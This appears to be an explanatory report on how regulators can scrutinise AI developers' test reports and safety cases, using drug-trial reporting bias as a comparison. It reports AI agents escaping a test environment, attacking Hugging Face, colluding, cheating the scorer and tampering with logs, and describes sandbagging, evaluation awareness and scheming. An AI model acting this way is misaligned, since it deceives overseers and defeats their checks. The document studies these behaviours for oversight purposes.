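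Selective reporting can happen without anyone meaning to deceive. Early runs of a new test often go wrong for ordinary reasons, such as a broken tool or a cut-off answer, so staff fix the fault and rerun the test. If they look harder for faults after an alarming score than after a reassuring one, the final score will tend to be too reassuring, even if every fix was justified. A log that gave the reason for each rerun would let a regulator check whether the fixes mostly moved the score in one direction.

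### The antidepressant trials that disappeared

The best evidence on how much selective reporting can hide comes from medicine. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report its trials to the drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Doctors mostly read about the same trials in journals, so researchers can compare the two accounts.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner's team searched the journals for each of the 74 trials covered by the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants. The trials included 12,564 patients.

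The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It considered the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals never published 22 of these, and another 11 appeared in articles that, in the team's opinion, made the result look positive. Readers could see from the published articles that the remaining three were not positive.

A doctor who read about all 51 published trials would have thought 48 of them, or 94%, were positive. The FDA judged 51% of all the trials, published or not, to be positive. The drugs also looked 32% more effective in the journals than in the FDA's data.

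Turner's team couldn't tell whether companies had failed to submit the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them. AI developers publish their own system cards, so journal rejection can't explain a missing result.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 11% of negative trials for the older drugs. The improvement followed new rules on registering trials and reporting results, but Turner and colleagues accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused much of it anyway. The sample is also small, at 30 trials, and covers only one type of drug.

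Six of the newer negative trials were never published. The other two were published only in a joint article, which used a different method from the main planned analysis to account for patients who dropped out. This method produced a statistically significant result for the two trials combined, and the article opened with that result. It didn't report that each trial had failed on its own until the fifth page of the results. Someone checking the article against a form would have found a result for both trials and no blank fields.

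### Outcomes that changed after the trial began

A trial's outcomes are what it sets out to measure, such as patients' scores on a depression scale after eight weeks. Researchers name one or two primary outcomes in advance and judge the treatment mainly on those. If they measure twenty outcomes and choose the primary one afterwards, they can probably find one that makes the treatment look good.

*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a study of 105 antidepressant trials, found ten negative trials that their authors had reported as positive by leaving out unfavourable outcomes or switching primary and secondary ones. Readers could not have discovered this without the FDA's reviews.

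CONSORT, a reporting standard for medical trials that 585 journals endorse, tells researchers to report every planned outcome and declare any changes. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) tested whether five leading medical journals that endorsed CONSORT were following it. They took all 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each article with a protocol or registry entry from before the trial began. They counted a changed outcome as correctly reported if the article declared the change, since there are often good reasons to change a plan.

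The study found that 58 of the 67 trials (87%) had undeclared discrepancies. In 13 trials, researchers left out at least one planned primary outcome entirely. Across all the trials, they correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones, and they added 365 outcomes without disclosing that they were new.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received.

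An official who relied on a similar checklist for AI reports could run into the same problem. Editors had endorsed CONSORT, but Goldacre and colleagues found the discrepancies only by comparing the articles with the original plans, which took between one and seven hours per trial. A regulator could find the time to do this for the few companies that train frontier models, but it would need an earlier plan for comparison, which it may not have.

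A second official record may not agree with the first. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared late-stage trials in high-impact journals with the results on the US government's trial registry and found at least one discrepancy in 74% of cases.

### When reporting became compulsory

A US law from 2007 requires the organisations behind many clinical trials, called sponsors, to post results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of collecting the last measurement of the primary outcome. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and used software to identify 4,209 trials whose results were due by September 2019. Sponsors had reported results for 40.9% of these trials on time and for 63.8% in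 total. The US government reported on time for only 31.4% of the trials it sponsored.

The FDA could fine sponsors more than $10,000 a day for each trial with overdue results. DeVito and colleagues suggest that so many sponsors ignored the law because regulators didn't appear to be enforcing it.

The registry did make missing results easy to find. Sponsors are legally responsible for keeping their entries accurate, so a trial that looks overdue shows a breach without any investigation, even if the sponsor only entered the wrong date. An AI regulator could write a similar rule requiring developers to explain any planned test that has no result by its due date.

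The law probably increased reporting even without fines. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found registry results for 46% of the universities' trials, and cites 77% for trials under legal mandates. The two groups may differ in other ways, so the law may not explain the whole gap.

Sponsors reported results most often when they needed the regulator's approval. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials that sponsors used to get psychiatric and neurological drugs approved. Sponsors had posted results for all 41 trials subject to the law's requirements, but for only 10 of the 101 trials that predated them.

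In 2026 the FDA estimated that 29.6% of the trials very likely to fall under the rules still had no results on the registry, and it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. It sent formal noncompliance letters to two companies in October (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*).

### Why AI tests are harder to track than drug trials

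The FDA could see which antidepressant trials were missing from the journals because it had the full list. Companies have to send it their protocols before starting any trial they want to use in an application, so they can't easily hide a trial or change its outcomes afterwards. They also can't sell the drug without the FDA's approval. AI developers don't need such approval to release a model in California or New York.

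A drug trial is also hard to start in secret, because it needs patients, doctors and a supply of the drug. A single employee can start an AI test by typing a command, and a team might run thousands of them in a week. Listing every run in advance would be impossible. A more practical list would cover the tests that the release decision depends on and give the following for each:

- the version of the model
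- the tools and safeguards that will be switched on
- the number of attempts
- the score that would cause concern.

Developers would sometimes have to change the list, for example when a colleague thought of a better test. They could record the date and reason for each change, and an official could accept declared changes, as Goldacre and colleagues did.

Even a perfect advance list of tests would help less with AI than with antidepressants. A company testing whether a drug works hopes to find an effect, which careless work usually makes harder to detect. A developer testing for dangerous abilities usually hopes to find none, so careless work helps it. The developer could list a weak test in advance, run it exactly as planned and report every result. Trials of a drug's side effects are a closer comparison, because the company would also prefer to find nothing, but Turner and colleagues studied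 only how well the drugs worked.

### Tests that make a model look safer than it is

Some tests understate a model's abilities because the testers haven't given it good enough tools. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute compared models that had basic tools with models that had the best software outsiders had built around them. On a set of programming tasks in late 2024, the better software raised the average success rate by almost 40%. In the past, even the newest model with basic tools did worse than the previous generation with the best software. The gap has since narrowed, though the institute isn't sure why.

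A developer that tested Heron with only basic tools could therefore report that it was no more capable than last year's models, even though users with better software would find it more capable. The official would see a low score and an accurate description of the tools. To recognise that the score understated Heron's capabilities, the official would need independent results from testers who had tried harder, or enough technical knowledge to see that the tools were poor.

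A model may also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently. Suppose Heron would break its instructions in 10% of real tasks, but it recognises 80% of tests and always behaves well in those. The developer will measure a rate of only 2% (0.2 × 10%) and report it in good faith.

The developer might find the problem by reading the reasoning Heron writes before it acts. If Heron wrote "this looks like a test" every time it recognised one, the developer could set those runs aside and find that it broke its instructions in 10% of the rest. A form could ask for both figures. But Heron might recognise a test without writing so. This is one reason to care about the UK institute's tests of how far Astra can control its written reasoning. The more control a model has, the less an official can conclude from its never mentioning a test.

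A model would have to underperform on purpose to get a misleadingly low score on a test of ability. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes do this when instructed to, but it had no evidence of any model trying it spontaneously. Its report covers models released up to October 2025, so the finding is weak reassurance about 2026 models.

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that passed its official tests but behaved differently in normal use. Starting with the 2009 model year, the company sold cars in the United States with software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. The cars met the legal limits in the laboratory and the paperwork was in order, but the US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that on the road they emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West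 Virginia University had discovered the difference by driving cars fitted with portable measuring equipment on ordinary roads. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software deliberately, whereas an AI model might learn to treat tests differently without its developer intending or knowing it. The equivalent of the road test for AI would be to compare test results with records of how the model behaves for real users.

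### Comparing a developer's report with outside results

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra includes results from OpenAI and from the UK AI Security Institute. The institute's tests covered a narrower range than OpenAI's, but the institute doesn't sell the model, and it disclosed that some of its tests were unfinished. If a form had asked only whether a government institute had tested the model, OpenAI could have answered "yes", and an official reading the form wouldn't have learned about the unfinished tests.

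The institute's wider research can also help officials judge whether a developer's results are plausible. Its trends report pools results from two years of testing more than 30 systems and deliberately avoids comparing particular models or companies, so an official can't use it to check a single score. But the institute did find that frontier models had been beating PhD biologists on its open-ended questions since 2024. If a developer reported in 2026 that its best model couldn't beat them on a similar test, an official would have good reason to ask how hard the developer had tried to get the model to perform well.

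The numbers are harder to compare directly. On OpenAI's test of laboratory troubleshooting, Astra did about a third better than the 80th-percentile expert. The institute found that the best earlier models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping troubleshoot laboratory experiments.

The two organisations used different tasks, and OpenAI compared Astra with an unusually good expert, so the results don't show that Astra is worse than those models or that OpenAI's test was poor. Refusals also matter, because if they count as correct answers, Astra did 74% better than the expert. An official with both sets of figures could ask OpenAI for the average expert's score, or ask the institute to run its own troubleshooting test on Astra with refusals switched off.

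Outside testers can also underestimate how capable models are. The institute acknowledges that it may generally do so, and it doesn't publish the details of its most sensitive tasks. If a developer and an outside tester both find that a model is safe, they may have missed the same thing.

### What the Hugging Face reports revealed

In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing company. According to CSIS, OpenAI said in a preliminary account that the models had obtained information that helped them cheat on the test.

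On 26 August, OpenAI published the findings of its internal investigation, and outside researchers published theirs. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) described the main findings and what OpenAI still hadn't disclosed.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported on a total of six days' work at OpenAI's premises for METR. They stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. A report with such a statement is more useful to an official than one whose redactions nobody outside the company has seen.

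In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that about 1,200 agents in separate environments had used an unauthorised message board. They found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the automatic scorer to accept it. They also tried to tamper with logs.

These findings raise questions that a typical report of scores and methods doesn't answer, such as whether the test runs were independent of each other. Developers usually assume they were when they report a margin of error. If 1,200 agents can share what they learn, their results may provide only as much evidence as a far smaller number of independent runs, and the true margin of error could be much wider than the reported one.

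Most of the problems in this section make a model look less capable than it is, but cheating can make it look better at a task than it is. An official who saw only the high score would overestimate the model's skill at that task and would not know that it had deceived the scorer, which might be more worrying. STREAM has no field for reporting cheating, which is understandable in a checklist for sets of biology and chemistry questions.

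The attempted tampering is also a problem for anyone relying on run logs. A log is good evidence of what happened only if neither the developer's staff nor the model can quietly change it. Developers would need to store the logs somewhere the model can't reach, and a regulator would need to ask how they did this.

There were warning signs weeks before the attack. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, OpenAI had accidentally given models impossible tasks during training, and the models had used shared systems to coordinate and cheat. OpenAI fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the agents had recreated their means of communication. An official who read only about tests of finished models could easily have missed this, because it happened during training.

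The outside investigators may not have had all the relevant information either. Greenblatt notes that OpenAI defined the incident period under review as 7–13 July, which would exclude those earlier warnings. METR has since set out what a fuller independent investigation should cover, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Its questions include which safeguards were active, whether the agents colluded or tried to deceive people, and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledges that such an investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

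A reporting form could include some of those facts for every test, such as whether any agent left its environment, contacted another agent or interfered with the scoring. But a developer can only report what it has noticed. In the timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI discovered the earlier cheating only after it had caused an outage.

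## Safety cases and risk reports: finding gaps in an argument

A developer can run the right tests, report every result honestly and still reach a conclusion that the results don't support. In an ordinary model report, the reasoning from results to conclusion may be a single sentence or run through several chapters, so a reader can easily miss a gap. In a safety case, the developer writes out each step and attaches the evidence for it.

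In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since included them in their safety frameworks. British industries have used safety cases since 1965, starting with nuclear power.

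### A small safety case

Heron, the invented model from the section on STREAM, scored 40% on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, below its developer's 50% level of concern. The developer could use this result in an inability argument, which holds that a model is safe because it isn't capable of the harm in question:

1. Heron can't enable a science graduate working alone to grow a known virus. This is the claim that the whole case has to support.
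2. Such a person can't succeed without expert-level help when experiments fail. The evidence is a set of interviews with virologists.
3. Heron can't give help at that level. The evidence is its score of 40%.

The argument is that Heron can't enable the graduate if it can't supply something the graduate needs, so statement 1 follows if statements 2 and 3 are true.

Heron's full results contain a defeater for each of those two statements. The experts said that failed experiments stop most people in the graduate's position, but statement 2 is true only if they stop everyone. Heron also beat the human experts when it had web search, which its users will also have, so statement 3 is probably false.

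Now suppose the developer leaves out statement 2. The case goes straight from a test about failed experiments to a claim about growing a virus. An official who knows no biology can see that something has to connect the two, and can ask the developer what it is. Feakins and colleagues found this kind of gap in a published example of an AI safety case, which gave evidence for the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two.

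The format helps less if statement 2 is included but false. Perhaps Heron could suggest a simpler procedure in which fewer things go wrong, so the graduate would rarely need help with failures. The case would look complete, and only someone who knew virology would see the problem.

### What a template can standardise

A template can have fields for the facts that a reader needs before judging the argument:

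- the decision that the case supports, such as a public release
- the kinds of harm it covers and the kinds it leaves out
- how bad an outcome must be to count as harm
- what the system consists of, including its tools, memory and monitoring software
- who will use it, for what, and under whose supervision
- how long the case holds, and which changes would end it.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) recommends that developers provide all of this, much of which was missing from the case under review.

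Filling in a reporting template cannot establish whether the reasoning is sound. Feakins and colleagues also object to turning good arguments into fixed standards. Safety cases come from a style of regulation in which the regulator sets a goal and each company argues that it has met that goal in its own circumstances. Developers who all had to copy Heron's argument would have less reason to look for other ways their own models could help someone grow a virus.

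Assurance 2.0, the method Barrett and colleagues used, is a compromise. It includes reusable pieces of argument, called theories, and a reviewer checks that the conditions for using each one hold. A library of theories could save developers and officials a lot of work, but checking the conditions still takes expertise.

### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind published the case in 2025 and applied it to Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals that its developer didn't intend. The argument has two parts:

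- To cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and the setting it is working in.
- Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities, as its test results show.

This structure can make the second part look very secure. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that Gemini lacks the stealth and 90% sure that it lacks the awareness, and that the two judgements are independent. The chance that it lacks at least one is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. But the case also depends on the first part, that severe harm requires both abilities. If the reader is only 70% sure of that, the chance that both parts are true is about 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.69. More tests of Gemini could hardly raise this figure, because nearly all the doubt is about the first part.

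The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end. Otherwise the reviewers worked from public documents.

Under Assurance 2.0, a case is finished when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. The reviewers first read the case separately to avoid influencing each other. They then searched each step for defeaters, worked out for themselves how Gemini could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments against relying on the developer's case. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, helped create Assurance 2.0, so he wasn't a neutral judge of how well it worked.

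The reviewers soon found that information was missing from DeepMind's safety case. DeepMind hadn't defined severe harm, so the reviewers used their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths in a single incident. DeepMind hadn't described the whole system either, so the reviewers drew up a model of it with eleven components, including memory, tools and safety monitors. They concluded that DeepMind had tested only one, the language model. The case covered "internal deployment", but the reviewers couldn't tell whether this meant use within DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

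They also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had relied on the case when deciding to release Gemini or had written it as research. Gemini's model card cites the case, but DeepMind's later safety framework calls its approach to this risk exploratory.

DeepMind limited the case to Gemini's "immediate successors" within four months, but specified no measurable sign that would show the case had stopped holding. Barrett and colleagues consider this a serious weakness because developers are trying to make models better at planning and at understanding their situation, both of which would help a model scheme.

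Barrett and colleagues don't separate the gaps a template would expose from the gaps that took expertise to find, but most of their findings are fairly easy to sort into these two groups.

| Finding | Would a template have exposed it? |
|---|---|
| No definition of severe harm | Yes |
| No description of the whole system or of who would use it | Yes |
| Unclear whether the case supported the release decision | Yes |
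| No estimate of the remaining risk | Yes |
| A loose time limit with no measurable conditions | Partly; the field would contain an answer, and someone would have to see that it was inadequate |
| A main claim about all severe harm, in a paper mostly about scheming | Partly; a careful reader could notice the mismatch |
| Severe harm may not require exceptional stealth | No |
| The sources cited on situational awareness don't support the claim that severe harm requires it | No; someone had to read them |
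| Some of the tests overlap or measure something else | No |

### Counter-examples and weak evidence

The most damaging objection was to the first part of DeepMind's argument. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company, so a model under similar oversight would need to be just as stealthy to do the same. Barrett and colleagues looked for cases where people had caused enormous harm without stealth.

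They considered two examples especially clear. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after it installed faulty software that sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

Knight Capital's loss was too small to meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, so only CrowdStrike is a counter-example. Both were accidents, and DeepMind could reply that a deliberate saboteur has to worry about getting caught. But DeepMind claimed that humans under default oversight "cannot cause severe harm", and a single accident is enough to refute a claim that strong. A model with access to the same update system could presumably cause the same harm on purpose.

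The reviewers also doubted the evidence for the second part. For each group of results, they asked whether the results were more likely if Gemini lacked the ability than if it had it. They judged that the stealth results moderately supported the claim that Gemini couldn't match the best humans on DeepMind's own tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked that level of stealth in real use. The reviewers reached the same verdict on situational awareness.

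They thought that only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's argument, and that two others were weak evidence against it. In one of those two, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35–56% of the time. DeepMind also hadn't shown that the models weren't sandbagging (doing badly on purpose).

Some of the objections would apply to any frontier model. For example, Barrett and colleagues write that engineers typically have to show a failure probability of about one in a billion for systems that could cause severe harm. To show this with 95% confidence by testing alone, a developer would need about three billion trials without a failure, since (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ falls to 0.05 when n is about 3 × 10⁹. Running that many trials is infeasible when an AI agent works for minutes or hours in each one.

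Barrett and colleagues call the case "unusually explicit" about its structure and some of its weaknesses, compared with most public justifications for releasing a frontier model. They attribute its gaps to the state of the field. They judge it by the standards for a release decision, which would be harsh if DeepMind intended it only as research.

It isn't clear how much Assurance 2.0 helped the reviewers find problems, because no other team reviewed the same case without it. The reviewers had studied the method for a week before they first read the case, and as a group they noticed many of the problems on that first reading. The more experienced reviewers noticed more. The group never developed some of its early doubts, such as the concern that a model might be partly able to scheme. Two reviewers later weighed the evidence formally and said the exercise was valuable but its outputs weren't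 directly useful.

### How to run a review

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers provide the basic facts about the system, identify the weakest parts of their argument, state what evidence would overturn it, and estimate the risk that remains. Where possible, developers should also let reviewers read logs and run their own tests. The safety case should list the company as its author instead of individual employees, because people find it uncomfortable to criticise a colleague's work or have their own criticised.

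Reviewers should try to show that the system is unsafe, and should analyse the risks themselves before reading the developer's analysis. They should also be able to discuss the case with the developer repeatedly during the review. Barrett and colleagues spent much of their time reconstructing information that DeepMind hadn't published. They write that closer contact would have let them reject the case early and ask for the missing information.

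A regulator could use a template for this early check. One official could send back a case that didn't define harm, and the experts would start reviewing only once the case was complete. Even then, if every review took as long as this one, the same six people could review only about four cases a year.

### When reviewers can ask questions

METR had much better access when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had both redacted and unredacted drafts. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers Claude Opus 4.6, METR read the unredacted report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions.

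Anthropic argued that there was a very low but not negligible risk that misaligned actions by Opus 4.6 would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. It discussed eight ways this could happen, such as the model sabotaging safety research or hiding flaws in code. METR agreed with the overall conclusion. For each main claim, it rated the reasoning and the information provided separately.

METR found significant issues with the reasoning behind 7 of the 15 claims it rated. It also rated the information for 14 claims and found no significant issues with it. A form that checked only for missing information would therefore have caught few of METR's objections.

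For example, Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do on its own was a small survey of employees, which METR didn't think would reliably catch dangerous new abilities. METR also worried that the model had recognised some of the tests as tests. METR said it would have been less confident in the overall conclusion if Opus 4.6 hadn't already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that a report filed on the day of release couldn't contain.

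METR's questions also uncovered information that other readers didn't have. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for incentives to seek power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Its staff had done a basic manual check of those environments. METR downgraded an objection from significant to minor because of these and other details.

Anthropic also told METR about problems with its experiments on whether Opus 4.6 could complete suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The model was probably worse at this than the report stated, which was reassuring, but the problems made METR slightly more concerned that other experiments contained undiscovered errors.

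None of this was hidden by the report's five redactions. METR thought the public would have learned little about the risk from the redacted passages, though Anthropic could have released part of one with little downside. An official who demanded the unredacted report and nothing else would have missed what Anthropic disclosed only in its answers.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), published in May, examines part of another Anthropic risk report. It criticises Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating all of it. DeepMind's case had a similar problem, since both developers addressed one route to harm and the reviewers thought of another. A template with a field for the risks considered can't reveal a risk that nobody at the company thought of.

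Anthropic planned to revise that section, so METR reviewed it both as it stood and with the expected changes. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original review, which gives METR's assessment of the report as Anthropic first wrote it.

METR still had to take many of Anthropic's answers on trust. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its systems, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The agreement excludes some categories of information, including model designs.

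### Paper safety

The people who write a safety case usually work for a company that wants to release the system. Someone trying to show that a system is safe also tends to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't, a tendency called confirmation bias.

In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The military had outsourced a safety case for the Nimrod in 2004–05. The judge Charles Haddon-Cave, who had led the official review, said in a speech to the nuclear industry that the case had missed obvious risks and called the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". Haddon-Cave (2017) listed other faults in the military's safety cases, including obscure language, too little input from operators, a prior assumption of safety, and audits that looked only at the process. Engineers use the term "paper safety"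 for safety cases with such faults.

*Misuse of safety cases* (Weits and Stanghellini, 2019) makes a similar complaint about the railways, that safety management in signalling projects seems to have become the same thing as delivering safety cases.

If an AI regulator's officials only checked forms for blank fields, they would be auditing the process, and developers' staff would learn to write whatever got the form accepted.

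### Whether developers should argue for safety at all

The Nimrod review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases". Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* makes a related proposal for AI. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, doubts that companies will write safety cases that deal seriously with the risks he worries about most. He expects a company that couldn't make a good case to carry on anyway, and its researchers to be under pressure to make a bad case look good.

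In a risk report, a company would instead collect evidence on both sides, including incidents, interviews with employees and whether it had kept its commitments. It wouldn't have to state how large the risk was. Independent reviewers would check the report and comment publicly on whether the redactions removed important evidence.

Greenblatt also considers the objection that developers should have to prove their systems safe. Evidence about new risks will often be sparse, and a company can avoid looking for more. Sparse evidence counts against a company that has to make a safety case, because the company can't show that its model is safe. In a risk report, the same evidence may look like a lack of danger.

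He agrees that the burden of proof should be on developers, but he doesn't expect a poor safety case alone to make anyone take strong action. He wants developers to admit when they can no longer argue convincingly that a model is safe. They could also include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise.

Feakins and colleagues think his criticism applies to how AI researchers have used safety cases, but not to how engineers use them. Engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system. They collect evidence about risks throughout, and may change the design because of it. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions engineers made during development, and the final tests are only one part of the evidence. AI developers tend to build a model first and then argue that it is safe because their tests found nothing wrong.

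This is a good argument for starting earlier, but starting earlier doesn't remove the bias. The Nimrod case came from an industry with long experience of the method. Feakins and colleagues note that the UK Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, so people in that industry also disagree about the remedy. In healthcare, Sujan et al. (2016) came closer to Greenblatt's view. After reviewing safety cases in six British industries, they argued that hospitals might do best to use safety cases to set out risks rather than to demonstrate safety to regulators.

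The two formats make different omissions hard for an official to spot. In a safety case, a missing step is visible, but a developer can leave out contrary evidence without leaving a gap in the argument. A risk report should contain that evidence, but if the developer doesn't have to reach a conclusion, the official may not notice that a whole category of risk is missing.

Safety cases and risk reports differ less in practice than in theory. Anthropic calls its document on Opus 4.6 a risk report, but it argues for a conclusion in steps that METR could rate one by one. Regulators could probably get most of the benefit of both formats by requiring a safety case with a section for the strongest evidence against it.

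### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

OpenAI has proposed something close to this for its own training. On 28 September 2026, after several incidents in which its agents got around their restrictions, it published guidelines for reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power.

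The documents would cover how the developer discourages bad behaviour during training, how it contains the model, and how it monitors the model. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes how OpenAI would check them:

1. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the safety case and gives an independent view of the risk.
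2. The training team responds.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security flaw, OpenAI activates a plan to pause all the affected runs.

The dissent report directly addresses confirmation bias, because its author's job is to find fault. But the author would still work for OpenAI and might hesitate to delay an important run. Under the guidelines, auditors would also get enough access to verify the case.

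A safety case for a training run should at least have a place for warning signs like those before the Hugging Face attack. But OpenAI's guidelines don't cover internal use or public release, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*. Bu describes a commitment to publish findings from investigations into serious incidents, but mentions only internal overseers and auditors as readers of the safety cases.

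The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz didn't know whether the plan would be enough, but thought it would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully carried it out (*Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*).

OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model now had to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. Two days earlier, it had signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards during training and internal use. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

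One of the four, Apollo Research, will spend four months examining specific claims, such as that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers' intentions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not findings just because they are unfavourable. Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

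## How reports go out of date

A model report can be accurate when a developer files it and misleading a few months later. Its tests may be too easy for newer models, or the developer may have changed the model or rewritten the safety framework that the report relies on. An official who compares this year's form with last year's can't be sure that a field means the same thing in both.

### One model, three time horizons

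METR measures how long a software task an AI model can complete. It has about 230 tasks, with a measured or estimated time that each would take a human expert. The model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, and β controls how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is 50%, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon.

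In June 2026, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted cheating attempts.

| How METR counts cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
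|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all; it discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

Each of these is defensible. When a model cheats, the attempt doesn't show whether it can do the task, and skill at finding exploits is worrying in itself. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, even though it seems neutral.

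METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't fully automate AI research, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

A developer could enter any of the three values in a form with one box for the time horizon. If it counted cheating as failure in one report and as success in the next, an official would see an enormous jump caused mostly by the change in scoring. To compare the reports, the official would need to know the scoring rule and how often the model cheated in each.

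Even the rate of cheating is hard to compare over time. METR writes that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

### Corrections and outgrown tests

In March, METR (2026) explained a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The method had made them all slightly too shallow, so β was too low. The error matters most for the strongest models, because they succeed at so many of the tasks and METR therefore has little data on where they start to fail.

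Suppose a model succeeds at 80% of four-hour tasks. Its time horizon is 16 hours if β is 1, but about 23 hours if β is 0.8.

Fixing the mistake cut the 50% time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 hours to just under 12. If Anthropic had promised extra safeguards for any model above 13 hours, Opus 4.6 would have needed them in February but not in March. The correction also made progress look a little slower, because it lowered the newest results most.

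METR recorded the correction in the dated list of updates on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. But a model report that had already copied the old figure would stay out of date until its developer noticed the correction and updated the report.

The correction is small compared with the uncertainty in the figure. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Other reasonable methods also give different answers. When METR used only its private tasks, the estimate fell to about 7 hours.

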